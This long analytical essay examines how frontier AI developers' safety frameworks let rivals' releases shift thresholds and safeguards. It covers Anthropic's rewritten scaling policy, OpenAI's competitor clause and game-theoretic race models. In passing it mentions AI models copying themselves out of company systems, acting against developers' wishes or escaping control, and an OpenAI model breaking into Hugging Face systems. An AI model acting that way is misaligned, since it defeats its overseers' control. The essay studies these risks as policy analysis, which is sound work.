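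A rival's public service is also a poor substitute for stolen weights, since its users can't retrain the model or run it unobserved. Weak refusals in a rival's online model may be relevant to how strict Google's own refusals should be, but they have little relevance to how well Google should guard its weights. An equally capable open-weight model would be a much better reason to accept weaker security.

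An employee who wants to leak a model can usually reach only their own employer's models, so the value of security against insiders depends very little on what other companies do. Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse risks to a new level, "2+", specifically to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Possible measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders.

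Security also prevents people from tampering with a model. If an attacker secretly trained Google's model to insert flaws into the code it writes, Google's customers would suffer regardless of how well other companies guarded their models. The same is true if a model tries to copy itself out of the company's systems, a risk Google also expects its security to reduce. The argument that an attacker could go elsewhere doesn't apply in either case.

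### Thresholds measured against what is already available

In the provisions discussed so far, a rival's release can change the safeguards a dangerous model needs, but not whether the developer classifies the model as dangerous. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google DeepMind measures its misuse thresholds against "a baseline without generative AI". Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology, this baseline doesn't change when rivals release new models.

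Google's earlier versions used less consistent baselines. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind compared help with biological and other weapons to the situation without generative AI, but compared help with major cyberattacks to what people could do with the AI tools of 2024. A model would reach one threshold for AI research if it could automate the work at a competitive cost relative to "humans augmented by AI tools", so the threshold would have become harder to reach as those tools improved. Version 3.0 removed both comparisons.

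Some other developers define their thresholds relative to current alternatives. Meta's criterion, as METR quotes it, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival's model already enables the scenario, Meta's model could fall below the threshold without having changed. But the word "uniquely" doesn't specify which alternatives count. If Meta compared its model only with textbooks and search engines, rivals' releases would make no difference.

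The February 2025 version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework refers to other models more directly. In rating a model's risk, Microsoft considers how much the model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. If a rival publishes a model's weights, a later Microsoft model can therefore receive a lower rating. Microsoft commits to applying safeguards until the risk is no higher than "medium", so a model with a lower initial rating needs fewer of them.

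Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at material help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Those tools presumably include rivals' public models. If so, a rival's release can raise a threshold, and an Amazon model that stays below it doesn't need the safeguards reserved for models above it.

xAI's refusal criterion, a cap on how many restricted questions the model may answer, works differently, because no other company's model affects the count. xAI could make the test easier by changing the questions, but a rival's release wouldn't do this for it.

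These four companies' wording dates from 2025, and any of them may have changed it since. The table compares it with Google DeepMind's current version.

| Developer | What it compares its model with | Can a rival's release move the threshold? | Can it change the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | For misuse thresholds, a world without generative AI; for release, other public models | No | Yes |
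| Meta | Other ways to carry out the threat scenario | Yes, if rivals' models count | Yes, if the model falls below the threshold |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes, through the risk rating | Yes, through the risk rating |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research or tools | Probably | Yes, if the model falls below the threshold |
| xAI (refusal criterion) | Nothing outside its own benchmark | No | No |

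There is a reasonable case for comparing a model with what people already have. Refusals and identity checks inconvenience legitimate users, such as biologists who study pathogens, and they barely hinder an attacker if anyone can download an equally capable model. A baseline without generative AI also becomes less informative over time, because more models exceed it, including some that add no further risk.

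But a developer with a fixed threshold can still use light safeguards for such a model if it justifies them. A threshold that depends on the market may not require that justification.

### The moving baseline

A threshold that depends on the market has another weakness, which appears only over several releases. Suppose that, without AI, 2% of novices who try to make a certain pathogen would succeed. Two companies treat a model as dangerous if it raises the success rate at least 10 percentage points above the rate with the best model already available. They take turns releasing models.

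| Release | Novices who succeed with it | Gain over the best available alternative | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first model | 9% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Company B's first model | 17% | 8 points | 15 points |
| Company A's second model | 25% | 8 points | 23 points |
| Company B's second model | 34% | 9 points | 32 points |

Neither company releases a model that it has to treat as dangerous, yet novices end up 17 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. If company B had released its second model first, the gain of 32 points would have been more than three times the limit. If the companies had measured every model against the original 2% baseline, company B's first model would already have crossed the threshold.

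This process can continue indefinitely. If each release may add just under 10 points, five releases can add almost 50. Smaller and more frequent releases make it less likely that any one of them will reach the 10-point threshold.

The thresholds also help raise the baseline. A model that stays below the threshold doesn't get the stronger safeguards meant for dangerous models, so novices can use almost all of its relevant abilities. The next company can then count those abilities as already available. If company A had protected its first model so well that only 3% of novices succeeded with it, the baseline would have risen by one point instead of seven.

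How fast the baseline rises therefore depends on what "available" means. A developer could count everything that existing models are capable of, or only what attackers can get out of them. The second measure is more accurate and more cautious, but it requires the developer to estimate how well other companies' safeguards work. For open-weight models the two measures are almost the same, because users can remove the safeguards.

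Each company in the example can truthfully claim that its latest model added less than 10 points, but the claim is a poor guide to safety because no company is accountable for the total of 32. A single company could produce the same result by comparing each new model with its own previous one. Google DeepMind guards against this by specifying a "non-Google" model in its example, but that doesn't help when two companies take turns using each other's models as the baseline.

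A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the point of comparison fixed, and Google already does something similar with updates to its own models. It decides whether a new version needs a full assessment by comparing it with the last version that had one. A series of small updates can therefore add up to a difference large enough to require new tests, even if no single update would. Google requires a new assessment only if it also believes that the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

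Google's treatment of rivals' models has no equivalent protection. Under version 3.1, Google would compare company B's second model with a world without generative AI, and would presumably classify it as dangerous. But when deciding how strong the model's safeguards needed to be, Google could still consider how little the release added to what was already on the market.

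## Anthropic's move from fixed limits to commitments that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind and OpenAI may do less than their frameworks normally call for if a rival's safeguards are weak. Anthropic instead promises to delay a sufficiently capable model if it is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if every close rival has strong safeguards. It makes no such promise if rivals are close behind and even one of them lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic adopted these terms in February 2026. Before then, its policy made training and deployment depend on the state of its own safeguards, with an exception that grew wider over time.

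### The exceptions of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the older policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. If a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards, Anthropic had to stop until the safeguards caught up.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. A commercial rival whose models were bad at refusing harmful requests would not meet this condition. Anthropic would use the exception only in consultation with governments,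 and would make its case public as far as possible.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic put a much broader exception in a footnote. It applied if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic required of itself, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it might then lower its required safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

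The footnote came six months before OpenAI's clause and was looser in most respects. Anthropic didn't have to rigorously confirm the rival's failings or stay more protective than the rival, so the footnote set no minimum level of protection. It also let Anthropic act before the rival had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic promised to press for regulation, which OpenAI's clause doesn't do.

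Readers could easily miss the footnote. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the main changes in version 2.0 at length but doesn't mention the footnote. According to the changelog, Anthropic was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, now separates Anthropic's own plans for each capability threshold from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy has no footnote or other clause that expressly permits Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival.

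How much rivals' conduct matters depends on the threshold. It matters little for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry continuously at that threshold.

The gap is much wider for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should also make a strong case that insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own initiative.

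Anthropic's own plans for this threshold are mostly tasks to complete. The company will run ambitious security research projects, log and analyze all critical AI development, test its models' behavior systematically, and publish the results with outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to argue that the risk was under control. The older policy would then have required it to wait, unless it invoked the footnote.

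Even the industry recommendations depend partly on other developers. Anthropic would base the necessary level of security on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies in such a regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so a working agreement would make the recommendation easier to follow.

Under the older policy, Anthropic had to write a special safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 replaced that policy, Anthropic concluded on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. The timing doesn't establish a motive, but Anthropic gave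 up its fixed limits when one of them was becoming hard to test for.

### The "highly capable" threshold

The conditional promises are in Appendix A of the policy, titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Two of its three scenarios apply only to a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has redefined that term twice since February.

In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could take over the work of a large, first-rate research team, or speed that work up enormously, in fields such as energy, weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic planned to test this only for AI research at first, by checking whether the model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year."

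Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. The second is easier to achieve, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily yield twice the progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, settled on the first meaning and gave two ways to reach the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
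- AI capabilities overall were advancing, or Anthropic expected them to advance, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It also had to be plausible that automated research was largely responsible, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

Version 3.4, from July, made the second test harder to meet. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to AI research. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas under version 3.1 it only had to be possible.

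Suppose that, without AI help, AI capabilities once rose by as much as 10 points a year on some index. Chips or good research ideas have since become scarcer, so capabilities would now rise by only 5 points a year without AI help, but with it they rise by 10. Under version 3.1, this counts as a doubling and meets the first part of the test. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 20 points a year.

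Anthropic says it wouldn't count AI help that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, because the overall pace might then stay constant. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and it admits that this has proved hard to define. The reasoning is coherent, but the narrower definition also postpones when Anthropic has to consider any delay under the first two scenarios. The model in the example does half of all the effective research, but under Appendix A it would not count as highly capable unless it could also replace Anthropic's researchers.

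A model that is dangerous in other areas, such as one that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, isn't "highly capable" unless it also passes the test for AI research. If Anthropic alone had a model with this biological weapons capability that failed the AI research test, the first scenario would not oblige it to delay. Its separate plans for the biological weapons threshold would still apply, including protections at least as strong as its current ones for the most likely routes to such a weapon.

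Rivals can't shift Anthropic's weapons threshold by releasing their own models. Since May 2026, Anthropic has asked whether a model lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. By "otherwise" it means, for example, with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is fixed in the same way.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

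Anthropic has not changed the wording of the three scenarios since version 3.0. The first, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

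Clear evidence of a lead is hard to get because Anthropic would have to know what several secretive companies are training and roughly when they will finish. The policy doesn't define "soon" or specify how long a lead must be to count as "significant". Anthropic also needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty begins, but the duty ends once Anthropic stops believing it has that lead, and the policy requires no particular evidence for this change of belief.

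A delay under the first scenario shrinks the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic is nine months ahead and regards a lead of under three months as insignificant, it can delay for at most six months before its lead stops being significant, assuming its rivals continue at the same speed. If its safeguards still aren't ready by then, this scenario no longer requires it to delay.

The second scenario, "Competitors have strong safety measures", covers a close race among careful companies. It applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or is developing a highly capable frontier model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and to delay development and deployment until it does.

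In this scenario, Anthropic measures itself against its rivals, whereas in the first it must show that the risk is contained. The difference may be small in practice, because the scenario applies only if the rivals can themselves show containment. Anthropic therefore has a duty that it would not have if its rivals were careless.

The word "all" makes this duty fragile. Suppose four close competitors each have an independent 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of their safety. The chance that all four do so is only 41%. A single rival that keeps its safety work secret can prevent the scenario from applying, even if that work is excellent.

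The third scenario, "General upleveling", doesn't depend on the threshold. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safeguard that reduces Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match the safeguard, but would "not necessarily" delay anything in the meantime. OpenAI's clause has no provision for raising safeguards when a rival does better. The cost condition limits when Anthropic's commitment applies, because a company that has invested less in security may find the same measure much more expensive than its rival did.

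### Close rivals with weak safeguards

Together, the scenarios leave a gap. The first four rows of the table assume that Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises in Appendix A | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
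| Strong evidence that all close competitors can show containment | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Competitors are close or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing specific to this case | No |
| Too little evidence about competitors' progress or safeguards | To use its best judgment | No firm promise |
| Strong evidence of a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost, whatever the model's capability | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

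Anthropic rewrote its policy to deal with the case in the third row. In the introduction to version 3.0, it describes a world in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, and gives this as the reason it can't follow its industry recommendations unilaterally. Safeguards may also matter most in this case, since a careless competitor has already raised the baseline risk.

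Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and expects rival C to finish a similar one in May. Anthropic's security isn't yet good enough to stop a leading state from stealing the weights. If two months isn't a significant lead, the first scenario doesn't apply. If C also has poor security, the second doesn't apply either. Anthropic may then go ahead in March. If C's model were two years away, or if C and every other close competitor could show that they had contained the risk, Anthropic would have to improve its security first.

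Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Both scenarios in which Anthropic promises to delay require it to have good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm a rival's failings. If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's ordinary requirements remain in force, while Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't clearly take effect.

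Anthropic does accept some procedural duties in the uncovered case. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own marginal risk is small. If it judges that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

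- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The last item continues the promise in the 2024 footnote. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can approve it. OpenAI's clause has no comparable requirement for approval by anyone outside management. Anthropic's duties govern how it decides and what it discloses, but they don't set a minimum level of safety that would prevent it from going ahead.

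### The statement added in version 3.1

In April 2026, Anthropic added a passage to Appendix A in version 3.1, stating that the commitments don't prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, such as declining to train or deploy a model. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer "even in cases not covered below."

Anthropic says on its update page that this was also true of version 3.0, and that it clarified the point after comments from readers. That seems right, since nothing in version 3.0 prohibited a pause. Anthropic later postponed training a new model in November 2026 without citing any safety incident, so the freedom to pause has had some practical value.

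The passage doesn't close the gap in the table. A company that strongly considers a pause and decides against it has kept its commitment. An outsider could criticize the decision but couldn't show that Anthropic had broken a commitment. Under version 2.2, an outsider could have shown this if the company had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and without invoking the footnote.

### Where accounts of the change go too far

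Anthropic's policy contains no promise to pause in some cases where the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, but Anthropic remains free to do so. In the second scenario, Anthropic promises a delay even when it has no lead, provided that its competitors have strong safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, which the policy doesn't say.

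Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, describes version 3 more carefully in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin writes that it abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" that would apply if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. This is nearly right, but the first scenario is still a unilateral commitment because it doesn't require any other company to act. It lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead.

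Version 3.0 removed the 2024 footnote's explicit permission to lower required safeguards, and it does not let Anthropic strip the safeguards from its current models whenever a rival releases something worse. Anthropic now says it will keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or report any noteworthy deviation. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

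Anthropic exaggerates the contrast between the two policies. In version 3.0, it writes that its previous policy committed it to reduce absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but a footnote in that policy had allowed for rivals' conduct for sixteen months. Version 3.0 changed the default. Anthropic previously had to invoke an exception to proceed without adequate safeguards, whereas now it has to delay only if it is in one of two scenarios.

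### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument is that reducing AI risk is a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that pauses alone may let "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace. It would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same case to *TIME* in February 2026. He doubted that Anthropic would help anyone by stopping training models, and thought unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

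The argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can often go to a careless rival instead. But Appendix A is about models that can automate AI research, and one of the main dangers there is that a model acts against its developer's wishes. A rival's model doesn't make that less likely. If two companies each have a model with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 9.75%. A third company with a similar model raises it to 14.3%, an increase of about 4.5 percentage points, which is almost as much as the 5 points it would add if it were the only company.

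Anthropic can't rely on the claim that its own contribution to this kind of risk is small, so it has to argue that its presence at the frontier makes the other companies' models safer, or that its research will prevent more harm than its models cause. In the example, its presence would have to cut each of the other two companies' risk from 5% to about 2.5% to offset the risk Anthropic adds. It may achieve this if its safety methods spread widely, but the policy doesn't show that it will. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others toward better practices, though he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

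In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, defends the company's rewrite of its policy. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". But he points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

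The earlier texts support Karnofsky on the warning, although the 2023 version described a far more extreme situation than the 2024 footnote. But if his point means that readers should have discounted the old promises because Anthropic could rewrite them, they should discount the scenarios in Appendix A for the same reason. Another argument for the change is that fixed triggers distort testing, because they give a company a strong reason to find that its model hasn't reached them.

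### The objections

GovAI gives the rewrite qualified support. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also values the new reports for their transparency, but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable. It thinks how Anthropic carries out the update and how others react will determine whether it does more good than harm.

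GovAI's preference for honesty is reasonable if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. But a promise that is damaging to break can still change behavior before it is broken. Employees can appeal to it, and a chief executive who wants to go ahead has to explain publicly why the company is abandoning it. Under version 3.4, employees could appeal to a promise of delay only if the evidence placed Anthropic in one of the first two scenarios.

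Critics and defenders also disagree about how much weight to give written promises relative to conduct. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including very strict biology filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions hurt the company, although he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. He considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a delay threatened its position at the frontier.

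### Risk Reports and the threshold in practice

The new policy relies on published arguments where the old one had limits, so the quality of those arguments matters. The first, in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, was that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

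Anthropic had revised its thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons by its next *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report found that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products, and that the company's research had become significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast. The company's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models already scored too well on them.

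By that account, Anthropic had no highly capable model, so the first two scenarios of Appendix A didn't apply. Only the third, which requires Anthropic to match affordable improvements, could have applied. The report also discussed marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds given everyone else's models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed its coverage of both marginal and absolute risk. But he complained that the report effectively conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also found it odd that the core threats still excluded cyberattacks.

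The revised weapons threshold also affected the findings. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give relevant actors significant uplift, but says they don't meet the new threshold, which requires a model to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic changed the threshold by revising its policy, without having to cite a competitor.

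METR disputed the finding on AI research in November, after Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". This is probably the threshold for automated AI research, which also defines a highly capable model.

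The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, adds that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under version 3.1, that would have been very close to the required doubling. Version 3.4, which also requires double the fastest earlier pace, took effect on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined.

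The policy lets Anthropic decide whether a model is highly capable, since a model qualifies only "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold. If the company came to agree with METR, it would next have to assess its competitors. If it had clear evidence of a significant lead, it would have to either show that it had contained the risk or delay. Without that evidence, it would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that all of its close competitors could show containment and it had fallen short of them.

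## How safeguards change when several developers condition them on each other

If developers A and B each have a clause like OpenAI's, each may relax its safeguards if a rival's are worse, but must stay more protective than that rival. On an invented scale from 0 (no safeguards) to 100 (the strongest possible), suppose A is at 80 and B is at 70. A may relax to 71. B can't then cite A to relax its own safeguards, because it would have to stay above 71 and is already at 70, so the decline stops there. A has given up most of its advantage over B, but the weaker of the two sets of safeguards is still at 70.

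The same is true of any number of developers that make this promise. The least protective developer has nobody to follow, so the lowest level of safeguards in the group doesn't change. The clauses can lower everyone's safeguards only if some developer is free to go below that level.

### A third developer without the promise

Developer C has an equally capable model, safeguards at 40 and no promise to anyone.

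| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 | A cites C and relaxes | 41 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | B cites C and relaxes | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 3 | C cuts its safeguards to win back customers | 41 | 41 | 20 |
| 4 | A and B follow | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 | C publishes its weights | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | A and B follow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B remain more protective than C whenever they relax. They still end up with almost no safeguards, because their promise only limits how far each developer's safeguards can fall below its rivals' and doesn't stop everyone's from falling together.

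The table assumes that C keeps cutting its safeguards. It may want to, because weaker safeguards mean fewer refusals and faster releases, and C loses that advantage once A and B have relaxed theirs too. But C may also foresee that they will follow and decide against another cut, which is Mowshowitz's argument for OpenAI's clause. The outcome depends partly on how quickly A and B respond. If they need a year to confirm what C has done, C keeps the advantage from each cut for a year. Rigorous confirmation protects against relaxing by mistake, but the delay weakens the clause as a deterrent.

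Even without C, A and B could keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other if they misjudge each other. Say each believes the other's safeguards are 10 points weaker than they are. A, at 80, thinks B is at 60 and relaxes to 61. B thinks A is at 51 and relaxes to 52. A then goes to 43, B to 34, and so on. Such errors are plausible because real safeguards don't have numerical scores.

### Risks that attackers can find elsewhere, and risks that add up

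OpenAI's clause also requires that relaxing safeguards not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Whether this requirement would stop the decline shown in the table depends on the kind of danger.

For some kinds of misuse, attackers can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Assume that a model's safeguard level is the percentage of attackers it stops, and that anyone who can get past strong safeguards can also get past weaker ones. At the start, 60% of attackers succeed by using C's model, and this doesn't change when A and B relax to 41. The share rises to 80% when C cuts its safeguards and to 100% when C publishes its weights. A and B never raise it by relaxing their own safeguards, so they could meet OpenAI's condition at every step.

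A and B have still removed a backstop. If a government shut C down after step 4, 79% of attackers would succeed with A's or B's model, compared with 30% if A and B had kept their original safeguards. The assumption that everyone who can get past A's safeguards can also get past C's also favors A.

Other risks add up across developers. A model might act against its developer's wishes, or an insider might misuse it, and neither danger depends on someone finding the company with the weakest safeguards. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

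Suppose five developers each carry an independent 2% risk, for a total risk of 9.6%. If one of them relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 6%, the total rises by 3.7 percentage points to 13.3%. With no rivals, the same change would add 4 points, so the rivals' carelessness does little to justify relaxing. If all five relax to 6%, the total reaches 26.6%.

Smaller steps are harder to police. If the chance rises from 2% to 3% at each of five developers, the total rises from 9.6% to 14.1%, but each step adds only about 0.9 points, which a company might not consider meaningful. A condition that each company applies only to its own latest change can therefore miss most of the increase.

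The total risk also depends on whether the companies' failures are independent. If all five companies rely on the same flawed method and would fail in the same circumstances, the total could be close to 2%, and another company using that method would add little. But a company that abandons a safeguard the others still have creates a new way to fail, so correlation between failures is a weak reason to relax safeguards.

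The marginal-risk argument is therefore reasonable for refusals in biology when an equally capable model is already easy to misuse, and strongest when that model's weights are public. For cyberattacks, it applies to a criminal who wants help writing malicious code, but not to a model that breaks into other systems on its own, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. It hardly applies to models that speed up AI research and might escape control. OpenAI's clause nominally covers such models, but they should almost never meet its condition on overall risk if OpenAI applies it strictly.

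### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Whether developers can help keep each other's safeguards in place depends on what each would do if it knew the others were keeping theirs. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from the outside. In this table, the first number in each pair is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
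|---|---|---|
| Both keep their safeguards | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A keeps, B relaxes | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A relaxes, B keeps | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both relax | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever B does, A gains a point by relaxing its safeguards. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its safeguards, and 1 instead of 0 if B relaxes them. B's position is the same, so both relax and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both kept their safeguards. If A promises to keep its safeguards as long as B does, B has no reason to believe it, because A would do better by breaking the promise. Enforcement can remove this incentive. For instance, a penalty of 2 points for relaxing would make keeping safeguards the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

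In the assurance game, A does best by keeping its safeguards if B keeps its own, because it gets 4 rather than 3. A conditional promise can then hold without a penalty. But it is also stable for both to relax, because neither company wants to be the only careful one. With these payoffs, A should keep its safeguards only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to keep its own. If A had four rivals and needed all of them to keep their safeguards, it would have to be about 84% confident in each, assuming they decide independently. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals when all of them have strong safeguards suits an assurance game, and it likewise requires Anthropic to be confident in every rival.

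Cooperation is easier to sustain when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Developer A can threaten to relax its safeguards if developer B does, and B may hold back if it cares enough about the future and expects A to find out soon. A competitor clause can serve as such a threat. If B relaxes its safeguards anyway, A carries out the threat by lowering its own, and much of any resulting harm falls on the public.

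Some evidence suggests that AI developers are in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that," but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

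Hassabis's answer is what a player in an assurance game would say. Amodei's fits either game, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual recklessness. Neither man gave up anything by answering as he did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also doesn't settle which game the developers are in. It warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, but that would hurt a lone careful company in both games. It also finds limited evidence on how well the voluntary safety measures that several leading developers share work in the long term.

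### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. The losing teams' safety levels have no effect on the risk.

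A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" toward the other team if that team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the equilibrium safety level is

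s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1,

where μ is the top of the range of possible capabilities, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or half a percentage point. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth 0.4 to it, so its expected payoff rises by 0.002. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. The two effects cancel, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

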